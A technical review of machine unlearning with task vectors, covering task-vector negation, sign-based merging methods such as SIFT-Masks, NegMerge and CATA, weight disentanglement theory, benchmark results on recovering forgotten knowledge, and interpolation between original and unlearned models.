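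Adding many task vectors together also reduces accuracy. A model that merged 200 task vectors, one for each of 200 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, answered questions about them no better than the pretrained model. Kuo and colleagues fixed this with SIFT-Masks. Before any training, they drew a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight. During fine-tuning on each data owner's examples, they reset to zero every change that didn't match the sign drawn for that weight. The positions of the remaining changes form that owner's mask, and when the owner uses the model, only the merged changes at those positions are applied. With the masks, the merged model gave the correct TOFU answers a probability above 90%.

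The signs had to be random. Other merging methods choose signs or masks by comparing all the task vectors, which lets information pass between owners, so removing one owner requires retraining every other owner's copy.

With 500 owners and requests arriving one at a time, retraining on all the remaining data after each request means training on about 125,000 owners' datasets in total, while the merging method needs 499, or 250 times fewer. Its initial training takes more steps, 10,000 for 500 owners compared with at most 800 for a single model trained on everyone's data. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where different users' data is similar, SIFT-Masks was also less accurate than that single model.

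### When one run mixed everything together

Most fine-tuned models come from a single run on mixed data, so there is no separate task vector for the forget set. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) tries to estimate one. It looks for a vector that, when subtracted from the fine-tuned model, leaves it responding to forget-set inputs as if the run had taught it nothing about them. It doesn't assume that the joint task vector is the sum of a forget vector and a retain vector, because the two kinds of data affect each other's training.

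Their method depends on how training changes a layer of a network. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, each training example changes the matrix only along the direction of the input that the layer received. The changes due to the forget set should therefore lie mostly along the directions of the forget-set inputs, and Tang and colleagues find that a few directions account for most of those inputs. For each layer, they choose the forget vector τ_F that makes this sum small:

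‖(τ − τ_F)·P_F‖² + a·‖τ_F·P_R‖² + b·‖τ_F‖².

Here τ is the joint task vector, P_F keeps only the part of a change that acts on forget-set inputs, and P_R does the same for retain-set inputs. The first term is large if some of the forget-set learning remains, the second if the subtraction disturbs the response to retained data, and the third if the subtraction is large overall. The numbers a and b set the balance among the three terms.

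With one forget direction and one retain direction, the best choice subtracts the fraction 1/(1 + b + a·c²) of the change along the forget direction, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose, for example, that b = 0 and a = 4. If the directions are at right angles, c = 0 and the method subtracts the whole change. At 60 degrees it subtracts half, and if the directions coincide it subtracts a fifth. So the method produces less forgetting where the forget set and the retain set use the same features.

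A developer can measure this overlap before changing any weights. Tang and colleagues use it to identify requests that their method can't handle, the extreme example being a request to forget randomly selected records. A random tenth of the training images produces inputs in much the same directions as the other nine tenths, so there is no separate part to subtract. For whole classes of images, they report that their method balances forgetting and retention better than the methods they compared it with, by up to 24% against one of similar speed.

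### Going past the original model

The classic evidence for extrapolation comes from a 2022 study by Ilharco and colleagues. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it to short text descriptions. They made a separate task vector for each of eight image datasets, including car models, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and used ImageNet as the control. They also tried to make GPT-2, a 2019 language model, less toxic by fine-tuning it on highly toxic online comments and subtracting the resulting task vector.

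| Model | CLIP ViT-L/14: accuracy on target tasks | CLIP ViT-L/14: accuracy on ImageNet | GPT-2 Large: toxic outputs | GPT-2 Large: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Negation | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | above 10 billion |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |

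Subtracting the task vector lowered CLIP's accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 percentage points, averaged over the eight datasets, and its ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points. Gradient ascent lowered target accuracy further but severely damaged the model. In GPT-2, gradient ascent eliminated toxic text only because the model could no longer produce ordinary text either.

Ilharco and colleagues generated a thousand samples from GPT-2 and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 1.8% of outputs toxic, with a perplexity of 17.2. Negating the task vector did better on both measures, although chance could explain part of the difference between 8 and 18 toxic samples in a thousand. In the smallest GPT-2, negation reduced toxic outputs only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

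Ilharco and colleagues used a random vector to test whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect. They drew a random number for every weight and rescaled each layer to the length of the same layer in the task vector. They then applied the random vector and chose λ in the same way as for the task vector. In CLIP, the random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as negation did, but lowered target accuracy by only 3.9 points. In GPT-2, it left both scores unchanged. As λ grew, the random vector lowered CLIP's target and control accuracy roughly together, so no value of λ gave a model that had lost one and kept the other.

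The selective effect must therefore come from the direction of the move. In a space with a hundred million dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the task vector, with typically only about a ten-thousandth of its length lying along it. Two models can be equally far from the original even though one has lost the target ability and the other has kept nearly all of it.

The comparison with gradient ascent favored negation, because λ was tuned for negation while gradient ascent ran for the full length of an ordinary fine-tuning run. When Ilharco and colleagues interpolated between the original CLIP model and the gradient-ascent model, they found better combinations of target and control accuracy than negation gave. The ascent direction was useful, and the damage came from moving too far along it. The 2022 results support the general idea of moving a limited distance in a well-chosen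 direction, but they don't show that negation finds the best direction.

Negation also worked unevenly across the eight datasets. On MNIST (handwritten digits), fine-tuning raised accuracy from 76.4% to 99.8%, and negation lowered it to 2.7%. On SUN397 (indoor and outdoor scenes), fine-tuning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 82.4%, and negation lowered it only to 50.8%. In general, the less a model gained from fine-tuning on a dataset, the less it lost from negation. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when a model has little to gain from fine-tuning, the task vector gives a less clear direction. They also tested whether the weakly affected datasets were less affected because they resemble ImageNet. Leaving similar classes out of the control test hardly changed the results.

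This limitation matters for unlearning because the material a developer most wants to remove may be what the model has learned best, such as a passage it can already reproduce word for word. Ilharco and colleagues recommend the interpolated form of gradient ascent for such cases.

The MNIST score also shows how far extrapolation can depart from the aim of unlearning. A model that couldn't tell the ten digits apart would be right about 10% of the time. A model that scores 2.7% is avoiding the correct answer, so it must still be somewhat sensitive to which digit is in the picture, unlike a model that had never learned digits.

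*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied negation to larger language models, including LLaMA-2 with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it on stereotyped and abusive text, subtracted the task vector at several values of λ and settled on 0.6. To measure bias, they used pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and one contradicting it, and counted how often the model assigned the stereotype a higher probability. An unbiased model would score 50%. LLaMA-2's score fell from 66.7% to 58.8%, while perplexity rose only from 8.79 to 8.89. Dige and colleagues report this as an 11.8% reduction, but it removes almost half of the score's excess over 50%. In the similarly sized OPT 6.7B, negation removed only a quarter of the excess.

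### Combining several task vectors by sign

A task vector also depends on how the developer ran the fine-tuning. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024) found that settings such as the learning rate could change CLIP's accuracy on the forget set after negation by up to 15 percentage points. Developers usually deal with this by fine-tuning many copies with different settings, searching for the best λ for each, and keeping only the best result. *NegMerge* combines all the copies instead.

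They compare the task vectors entry by entry. If an entry has the same sign in every vector, they keep the average of its values. If the signs differ anywhere, they set the entry to zero. They then subtract the merged vector in the usual way. Three invented task vectors with four entries each show the rule:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task vector | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
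| Second task vector | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third task vector | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Merged vector | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Every run trains on the same forget set, so changes with the same sign in every run probably come from that data, while changes with mixed signs probably come from the settings. In SIFT-Masks, by contrast, the signs are random, and Kuo and colleagues fix them in advance to keep the owners' data apart. This rule's signs depend on every run, and the method offers no exact guarantee.

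With thirty task vectors, between 7% and 10% of the entries survived. If the signs were independent coin flips, only about two in a billion would agree across all thirty vectors, so the runs clearly share a lot. They share the forget set, but they also share the starting weights and whatever effects fine-tuning on any set of pictures has on CLIP.

To test this reasoning, Kim and colleagues subtracted only the agreeing entries, only the conflicting entries, or all of them. ImageNet accuracy was close to 60% each time. The smallest CLIP model originally had 59.6% accuracy on the car dataset. Subtracting the agreeing entries lowered this to 27.4%, subtracting all entries lowered it to 31.7%, and subtracting the conflicting entries lowered it to 40.2%. The agreeing entries are more specific to the forget set, as the reasoning predicts. But subtracting the conflicting entries still lowered accuracy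 by 19.4 points, so they aren't just noise from the settings.

The improvement over ordinary negation is modest. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the merged vector lowered average target accuracy to 17.3%, against 19.2% for the best single task vector, with the same ImageNet accuracy. Merging more vectors did not always help, as fifteen gave slightly better forgetting than thirty on the car dataset. The clearer benefit is a shorter search for λ. With thirty copies and twenty values of λ, the usual procedure evaluates 600 models and NegMerge evaluates 20, although both require training all thirty copies first.

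Kim and colleagues also compared their method with a retrained reference model, which was not possible in the CLIP experiments. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, randomly chose a tenth of the training images as the forget set, and made the task vectors by fine-tuning the trained network on those images.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
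| Retrained reference | 94.8% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Best single task vector | 94.9% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| NegMerge | 96.6% | 99.2% | 92.7% |

The retrained reference's score shows that the right amount of forgetting here is small. The best single task vector matches that score almost exactly but loses nearly three points on new images. NegMerge forgets slightly too little but does less damage. On average across these three scores and a test of whether an attacker can tell that the forgotten images were in the training data, NegMerge differed from the reference by 1.07 points and the single vector by 1.62. Kim and colleagues acknowledge having no theoretical justification for the sign rule.

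## When subtraction hits the wrong knowledge or leaves the target behind

Subtracting a task vector can damage abilities the model should keep, and it can leave some knowledge of the forget set in place. Both failures depend on how much each output changes as the weights move along the task vector. For a small move, a short calculation gives this change.

### How a small subtraction changes an output

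Let f(x; θ) be one output of the model for an input x, such as the score it gives to a particular next token. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) lists how fast that output changes with each weight. For a small scaling coefficient λ,

f(x; θ − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ) − λ·τᵀ∇f(x; θ).

The inner product τᵀ∇f is the sum of the products of matching entries in the task vector and the gradient. An output on the retain set keeps its value only if this sum is close to zero, meaning that its gradient is nearly at right angles to the task vector, while an output on the forget set changes only if the sum is well away from zero.

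Subtracting the earlier task vector (0.4, 0, −0.2) with λ = 0.5 lowers an output with gradient (1, 3, −1) by about 0.3, because the inner product is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. An output with gradient (1, 5, 2) has an inner product of zero and doesn't change, although it depends on all three weights. An output with gradient (2, 0, 1) also falls by about 0.3, and if it belongs to the retain set, the subtraction has affected knowledge it should have preserved.

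The task vector is itself built from gradients. In a short fine-tuning run, every step adds multiples of the gradients on the forget examples xᵢ, so τ ≈ Σ βᵢ·∇f(xᵢ; θ), where training determines the numbers βᵢ. Substituting this into the formula gives

change in f(x) ≈ −λ·Σ βᵢ·∇f(xᵢ; θ)ᵀ∇f(x; θ).

Each term compares one forget example with x using the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity that is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. A smaller λ protects a retained fact whose gradient is similar to those of the forget examples, but it protects the forget set just as much.

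The approximation leaves out a term of (λ²/2)·τᵀHτ, where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Doubling λ doubles the first-order change but quadruples this term, so an output that barely changes under a small subtraction can change substantially under a large one. In the toy model with two weights, the output for x = 1 is w₁w₂, and its gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1). The task vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to that gradient, so the first-order formula predicts no change. The true output is (1 − λ)(1 + λ) = 1 − λ², which is 0.99 at λ = 0.1, 0.75 at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 1.

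### Weight disentanglement

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether the first-order formula explains why task vectors work in CLIP. They replaced each fine-tuned network with its linear approximation around the original weights. The approximation did much worse than the fine-tuned network on the fine-tuned tasks, so ordinary fine-tuning takes CLIP outside the range where the approximation is accurate.

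Even so, subtracting the same task vectors caused more forgetting in the linearized models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, a method they call fine-tuning in the tangent space. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight target tasks, with λ chosen to keep 95% of ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | ViT-B/32, target | ViT-B/16, target | ViT-L/14, target | ViT-L/14, ImageNet |
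|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Negation, ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| Negation, linearized after fine-tuning | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Negation, fine-tuned in the tangent space | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 72.5% |

The best result is close to the 5.2% that a ViT-L/14 with random weights scores on these tasks. In a linearized model, the first-order formula is exact at every λ, and only overlapping gradients can cause collateral damage. But the developer must also deploy the linearized model, which takes more compute to run than the ordinary network by a constant factor.

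To explain why negation works at all outside the linear range, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, weight disentanglement. For two tasks with separate sets of inputs and any coefficients a₁ and a₂ in some range, it requires

- f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁) for inputs from task 1,
- f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + a₂τ₂) for inputs from task 2, and
- f(x; θ₀ + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) for all other inputs.

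Each task vector then affects only its own task's inputs, though the effect there may be nonlinear. Negation uses a negative coefficient. The condition protects the retain set, but it doesn't ensure that the target is forgotten, because it doesn't constrain how a task's own outputs change.

Departures from the condition are measured by the disentanglement error, which is how often adding the second task vector changes a prediction on the first task's inputs, and vice versa. In CLIP, this error was small near the original weights and grew once both coefficients exceeded 1. This is consistent with the best λ usually being below 1 in practice.

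Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 networks from random weights, the networks averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding the eight task vectors produced a model with 5.5% accuracy, about the same as before any training. A developer who uses negation therefore relies on a structure that pretraining happened to produce. The eight tasks used with CLIP also differ far more from one another than a typical forget set differs from its retain set. In TOFU, for example, both sets are about invented authors.

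*Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) cites evidence that task vectors still interfere after linearized fine-tuning, and tries to give ordinary networks the benefits of linearized ones. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty during linearized fine-tuning that discourages changes to the model's behavior on other tasks. The penalty doesn't need data from those tasks, which would help a developer who no longer has the retain set.

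### A theorem for related tasks

In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed what happens when tasks are related. Their model is a Transformer with one single-head attention layer, followed by a small two-layer network. Unlike Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, they didn't linearize it.

Each input is a sequence of tokens, and each task has a pattern, the unit vector μ. Every token is μ, −μ or one of many irrelevant vectors at right angles to μ. The correct label is +1 if μ occurs more often than −μ, and −1 if it occurs less often. The theorem assumes a wide enough network, large enough training batches and enough training steps for the fine-tuned model to learn its task almost perfectly.

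For two tasks with patterns μ₁ and μ₂, the inner product α = μ₁ᵀμ₂ measures how they are related. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if α = 0, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. Li and colleagues add the task vector for task 1 and subtract λ times the one for task 2:

θ = θ₀ + τ₁ − λτ₂.

They count this as successful unlearning if the loss on task 2 stays above a fixed level while the loss on task 1 is at most about ε + |λ|·β. Here ε is the small error left after fine-tuning and β is a small constant. The theorem guarantees success in these ranges:

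| Relation between the tasks | Values of λ |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant, α = 0 | zero or more |
| Contradictory, α < 0 | from a threshold near zero up to the order of 1/α² |
| Aligned, 0 < α < 1 − c, for a constant c | from −c/2 to 0 |

Li and colleagues state the threshold for contradictory tasks differently in different places, but the upper limit is always the same. For irrelevant tasks, a very large λ still does harm because the bound on task 1's loss grows with |λ|.

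In the aligned case λ is zero or negative, so the theorem covers adding a little of task 2's vector, not subtracting it. A simplified picture, in which each task vector is just its pattern, shows why. Subtracting μ₂ from μ₁ leaves 1 − α along μ₁ and α − 1 along μ₂. With α = 0, task 1 keeps its full strength of 1. With α = −0.8, its strength rises to 1.8, because subtracting an opposed pattern reinforces it. With α = 0.9, only 0.1 is left, so the subtraction destroys the task it should have preserved.

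The theorem is weaker evidence for unlearning than its wording suggests. The analysis assumes that the weights before fine-tuning are random, so the starting model has learned neither task. Setting λ = 0, which subtracts nothing, therefore counts as successful unlearning of an irrelevant task. The theorem shows that a model can keep task 1 while doing badly on task 2, which is easier than removing task 2 from a model that has learned it.

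Li and colleagues also tested the three cases on a real image model that classified digits, colored red or green, as odd or even. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In task 2, 50% (irrelevant), 90% (aligned) or 5% (contradictory) of odd digits were red, and the same percentage of even digits were green.

| Relation | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Task 2 accuracy from color alone |
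|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% | 5% |

No subtraction helped for aligned tasks, as the theorem suggests. But the last column, derived from the color shares, gives a simpler explanation of all three results. A model that ignored the digit's shape and classified every red digit as odd would get almost exactly these scores, including about 95% on task 1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that negation can remove one skill and leave a different one working.

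### Three novels

Li and colleagues then tried negation on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They made the original model by fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, and they wanted to remove the first Harry Potter book from it. To get a task vector, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained Phi-1.5 on that book alone. They scored the models with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the generated text and the real text.

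| Book | Similarity to the first Harry Potter book | Rouge-L after subtraction, λ = 1 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter book | – | 0.139 | 37.23% |
| Second Harry Potter book | 0.498 | 0.150 | 34.71% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.239 | 0.168 | 15.13% |

The similarity is the average cosine between the outputs of models fine-tuned on each book, so a developer can compute it before subtracting anything. It correctly predicted which of the other two books the model would lose more knowledge of.

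The damage to the second Harry Potter book is a failure if the aim is to remove the influence of only one book, since the model lost the second almost as completely. It might be welcome if the aim is to make the model forget Harry Potter altogether. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, the subtraction works badly as untraining and better as unlearning. Neither aim calls for the damage to *Pride and Prejudice*, which lost about a seventh of its score.

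The percentages imply that the original model scored only about 0.22 on the first book, so it was far from reciting the text. The fall to 0.139 could reflect generally worse writing as well as forgetting. When Li and colleagues used LoRA, which trained only 0.35% as many weights, the subtraction was more selective. The first book's score fell by 35.53%, the second's by 24.11% and *Pride and Prejudice*'s by 13.83%.

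### Task vectors in recent benchmarks

Two recent comparisons include negation as one of six unlearning methods. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) made each task vector by fine-tuning the model until it overfitted the forget set. They did no training on the retain set, and they fixed λ at 1 instead of doing the usual search for a value that limits the damage.

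Recovery here means the share of forgotten answers that came back through rewording the prompt or sampling several answers, without any change to the weights.

| Test material | Task vector, reworded prompt | Six-method average, reworded prompt | Task vector, sampling | Six-method average, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 83.3% | 51.2% | 66.7% | 33.8% |
| Harry Potter books | 50.0% | 30.7% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
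| WMDP (biology) | 65.2% | 54.4% | 41.0% | 31.3% |

With reworded prompts, task vectors had the highest recovery rate of the six methods on all three sets. The task-vector rates for the news articles and the books are all exact multiples of one sixth, so they may be based on very few questions. The WMDP rates don't have this pattern, and the gap between task vectors and the other methods is smaller on that set.

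Zhang and colleagues also ran the unlearning methods for longer than recommended and checked them at five points. With more training, the methods tended to go from leaving the knowledge recoverable to giving irrelevant or meaningless answers. No method kept both recovery and damage low.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, asked whether forgotten facts were still available through indirect questions. If a model has forgotten that someone was French, for example, it might still say which continent they were a citizen of. Forget quality is the percentage by which accuracy falls relative to the original model, so 100 means that no correct answers remain. Task vectors scored as follows:

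| Type of question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 59.0 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| Chain of linked facts | 63.5 | 70.5 | 76.8 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 27.6 | 40.6 | 52.1 |
| Ruling out the alternatives | 34.9 | 25.8 | 31.6 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the unlearned model kept 41% of its accuracy on direct questions but 72% on questions that reason backwards. Subtraction therefore made some ways of reaching a fact much less reliable than others. Part of the gap may come from guessing, since ruling out alternatives leaves fewer possible answers. Comparing the model with a retrained reference would show how much. Task vectors ranked in the middle of the tested methods on the smallest model, but on the largest they gave the best forget quality on five of the seven question types.

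Storing the unlearned model's weights at lower numerical precision was the most effective recovery test against task vectors. Across the three models, it brought back 39% to 66% of the forgotten answers to direct questions, compared with 78% to 87% for gradient ascent and NPO. Rounding can cancel a weight change smaller than the rounding step, so negation may have changed the weights more than the other two methods did, though only the weight distances could confirm this.

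The two studies rank the methods differently on recovery through the prompt. Task vectors did worst in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 benchmark their recovery rate for direct questions on Llama-3.1-8B was only 12.9%, against 51.9% for gradient ascent and 59.2% for RMU. The studies used different test questions, so neither ranking is likely to hold for every kind of knowledge.

Qian and colleagues measured utility with a test of general reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, PALU, which concentrates its changes on the first tokens of an answer, caused the strongest forgetting, but the model kept only 49.9% of its original reasoning score. With RMU, the model kept 99.2% of its score but forgot little. Task vectors fell between these two methods on forgetting, resistance to recovery and utility.

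### Repeated requests

A developer who receives deletion requests over months has to unlearn repeatedly. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the damage builds up. Each round of unlearning reduces the model's general ability somewhat. Earlier rounds also partly erase the data that later requests target, so using the same strength for every request removes too much.

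They showed the second problem by using NPO to remove five parts of TOFU in sequence. The model's probability for the correct answers in each later part had already dropped substantially before that part was removed. At a similar level of forgetting, removing the parts in sequence also reduced general ability more per request than removing each one from a fresh copy of the original model.

In a logistic model, the size of a gradient-ascent step on an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If an earlier unlearning request has lowered p from 0.9 to 0.5 on similar data, the next request starts with steps five times as large, although less remains to forget. Wuerkaixi and colleagues proved that for two sufficiently similar datasets, unlearning the second changes this model more if it has already unlearned the first.

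In the same setting, they proved that the task-vector method converges, while gradient ascent never does because its gradients stay above a fixed size. Convergence makes excessive forgetting easier to avoid, but subtraction can still damage the model, depending on λ and on overlapping gradients. Task vectors can also cause too much forgetting when unlearning requests are repeated. Fine-tuning has steeper gradients on low-probability answers, so a partly forgotten dataset can produce a longer task vector.

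Wuerkaixi and colleagues' remedy, ALKN, changes how the developer trains each task vector:

- It gives less weight to answers that the model has already partly forgotten. The weight on a token with probability p is σ(s·(p − 1)), where σ is the logistic function and s is a setting. With s = 5, the weight is 0.5 at p = 1 and 0.018 at p = 0.2.
- It learns a mask that limits training to the weights most relevant to the current request, which encourages different requests to change different weights.
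- It lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier requests relied on.

They report that ALKN kept over 95% of general ability after a sequence of requests, while some other methods lost all of it.

Later unlearning requests can also partly undo earlier ones. When Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed ImageNet classes from CLIP one after another in *CATA*, accuracy on a removed class fell sharply at first, then partly recovered after later removals. The first-order formula allows for this, because subtracting a new task vector raises an old forget-set output whenever the vector's inner product with that output's gradient is negative.

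Lin and colleagues attribute the recovery to conflicts between task vectors. If removing one class lowers a weight by 0.4 and removing another raises it by 0.1, the two changes partly cancel. Their remedy works in four steps:

1. For each request, fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the forget set and compute the task vector.
2. Keep only the largest 30% of its entries and set the rest to zero.
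3. For each weight, add up the stored changes from all requests so far to find the dominant sign, then average only the changes with that sign.
4. Apply the combined change to the original weights with a coefficient of 0.7.

In the example, the weight falls by 0.4 before scaling, whereas simple addition would lower it by 0.3. NegMerge would drop this entry because the signs disagree. In CATA, each task vector comes from a different request, so discarding the minority change could make the model forget that request's class less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues still report near-zero accuracy on all the removed classes, and less recovery than with the methods they compared CATA to.

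Saving a separate task vector for every possible deletion takes a lot of space because each is as large as the model. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) compress a collection of task vectors into fewer basis vectors and rebuild an approximate task vector when someone requests a deletion. Their bound on the unlearning error depends on the rebuilt vector's accuracy, so the method lacks the exact guarantee that Kuo and colleagues obtained. Every basis vector is also a weighted average of the original task vectors, so traces of deleted data can remain in the store.

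CATA creates a larger version of this problem. It starts each update from the original weights, so the developer has to keep a model that still contains everything people have asked to remove. This may be acceptable for a company that wants its public model to stop producing certain material. But if the law requires the company to erase the data's influence, it may have to delete the original model too, and CATA can't process the next request without it.

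## Interpolating between the original and the unlearned model

A developer who has kept the original model can examine the unlearned one by interpolating linearly between their weights. Testing the interpolated models in order, from original to unlearned, shows where the forgotten material disappears and whether performance on anything else drops along the way.

### How to run the interpolation

1. Choose 11 to 16 evenly spaced values of t, with t = 0 at the original model and t = 1 at the unlearned one. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use 16. Add more values wherever a score changes sharply between neighboring points.
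2. Mix the two sets of weights at each t and keep the result in 32-bit precision. Unlearning may change a weight by only one rounding step of a 16-bit format. If the developer rounds the mixture to that format, the weight keeps its old value until t = 0.5 and then switches to the new one, which can create a false jump in the middle of the line.
3. If the network uses batch normalization, recompute its statistics at each t, including the two ends. Batch normalization rescales the activity in a layer using a stored mean and variance, and a mixture of two models' stored values usually doesn't fit the activity in the interpolated network. The developer resets them and passes training images through the network without changing any weights. Retain-set images are the safer choice, because forget-set images would let the forget set influence the model again. Most language models normalize each input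 separately and don't need this step.
4. Score every model on the same test items, and plot the retain-set and forget-set scores as separate curves.
5. Use several measures of forgetting, including the loss on the forget-set text. If a retrained reference exists, mark its scores on the plot as the target.

### Three ways to calculate a barrier

Reducing these curves to a single barrier height is harder than for two ordinary models. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) defines linear connectivity only for two models with about the same error rate, but the original and unlearned models differ by design on the forget set. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) adds that when two models perform very differently, the absence of a barrier doesn't mean that the models between them perform well.

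Researchers measure the rise in loss from three different baselines. Frankle et al. and Kiss et al. use the mean of the losses at the two endpoints. *Manifold Metric* (2024) uses the linear interpolation between those losses. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses the higher endpoint loss, as do Cheng and Amiri when they calculate barrier heights. The table applies all three baselines to invented losses.

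| Curve | Loss at t = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Above the mean of the ends | Above the straight-line mixture | Above the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set, early bump | 1.00, 1.18, 1.15, 1.14, 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Forget set, late forgetting | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.9, 4.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forget set, early forgetting | 0.1, 2.3, 3.5, 3.9, 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Forget set, peak in the middle | 0.1, 1.5, 4.9, 4.5, 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

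The mean of the ends gives the same height, 2.0, for late and early forgetting. The straight-line mixture separates the two, but its height of 1.4 for early forgetting shows only that most of the forgetting happens near the original model, not that there is an obstacle. The worse end gives a positive height only where an interpolated model has a higher forget-set loss than the unlearned model, which may mean that the interpolated model has broken down.

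On the retain set, however, measuring from the higher endpoint loss can hide a real bump. In the first row, unlearning raised the retain-set loss from 1.00 to 1.20, so any bump below 1.20 counts as zero. Linear interpolation between the two endpoint losses is therefore the better baseline for the retain set, while the higher endpoint loss is better for finding true peaks on the forget set. The plot is still necessary because early and late forgetting both have a height of zero above the higher endpoint loss.

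The loss can also dip below both endpoints before it rises, as *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports. In such cases, the paper measures the barrier from the average loss at the dips. If the retain-set losses along the path are 1.00, 0.90, 1.05, 0.95 and 1.00, all three conventions give a barrier of 0.05, while measuring from the dips gives 0.125.

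On the retain set, a short formula predicts the barrier. If both models lie at minima of the loss with similar curvature, *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) approximates the rise above the straight-line mixture as

B(t) ≈ ½·t(1 − t)·dᵀHd,

where d is the difference between the two sets of weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rise is largest at t = 0.5, where it equals dᵀHd/8. Moving the weights by 10 in a direction with curvature 0.0001 gives a barrier of about 0.001, while moving them by 1 in a direction with curvature 1 gives 0.125. The formula doesn't apply to the forget set, because a successful unlearning method moves the model far from any minimum of the forget-set loss.

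### Forgetting is uneven along the line

Cheng and Amiri interpolated between original language models and versions unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SimNPO, a later variant of NPO. They found that the interpolated model behaved much like the original for much of the line and that strong forgetting appeared only in certain stretches, so forgetting did not increase in proportion to t. The retain-set curves had a different shape from the forget-set curves.

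Different measures of forgetting also changed at different points. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures verbatim memorization by giving the model the beginning of a forget-set passage and comparing its continuation with the real one. It measures knowledge memorization with questions about the content. Both scores use Rouge-L.

On MUSE, verbatim memorization fell before knowledge memorization as t increased. Similarly, on TOFU, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell early and smoothly, while forget quality, a statistical comparison with the retrained reference, improved later. Cheng and Amiri call this "first suppress, then unlearn". In their account, the model first stops reproducing the text while retaining much of its content, and deeper forgetting follows.

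### Two stages or two thresholds?

The same order would appear if a single quantity declined steadily and the two tests had different thresholds. To copy a long passage, a model must choose the right token many times in a row, and after one mistake it continues from its own wrong text. Answering a question may take only a few correct tokens.

Suppose the model chooses each token correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, and gets credit only for tokens before its first mistake.

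| Probability of a correct token | Average share of a 100-token passage | Average share of a 3-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0.99 | 63% | 98% |
| 0.97 | 31% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 81% |

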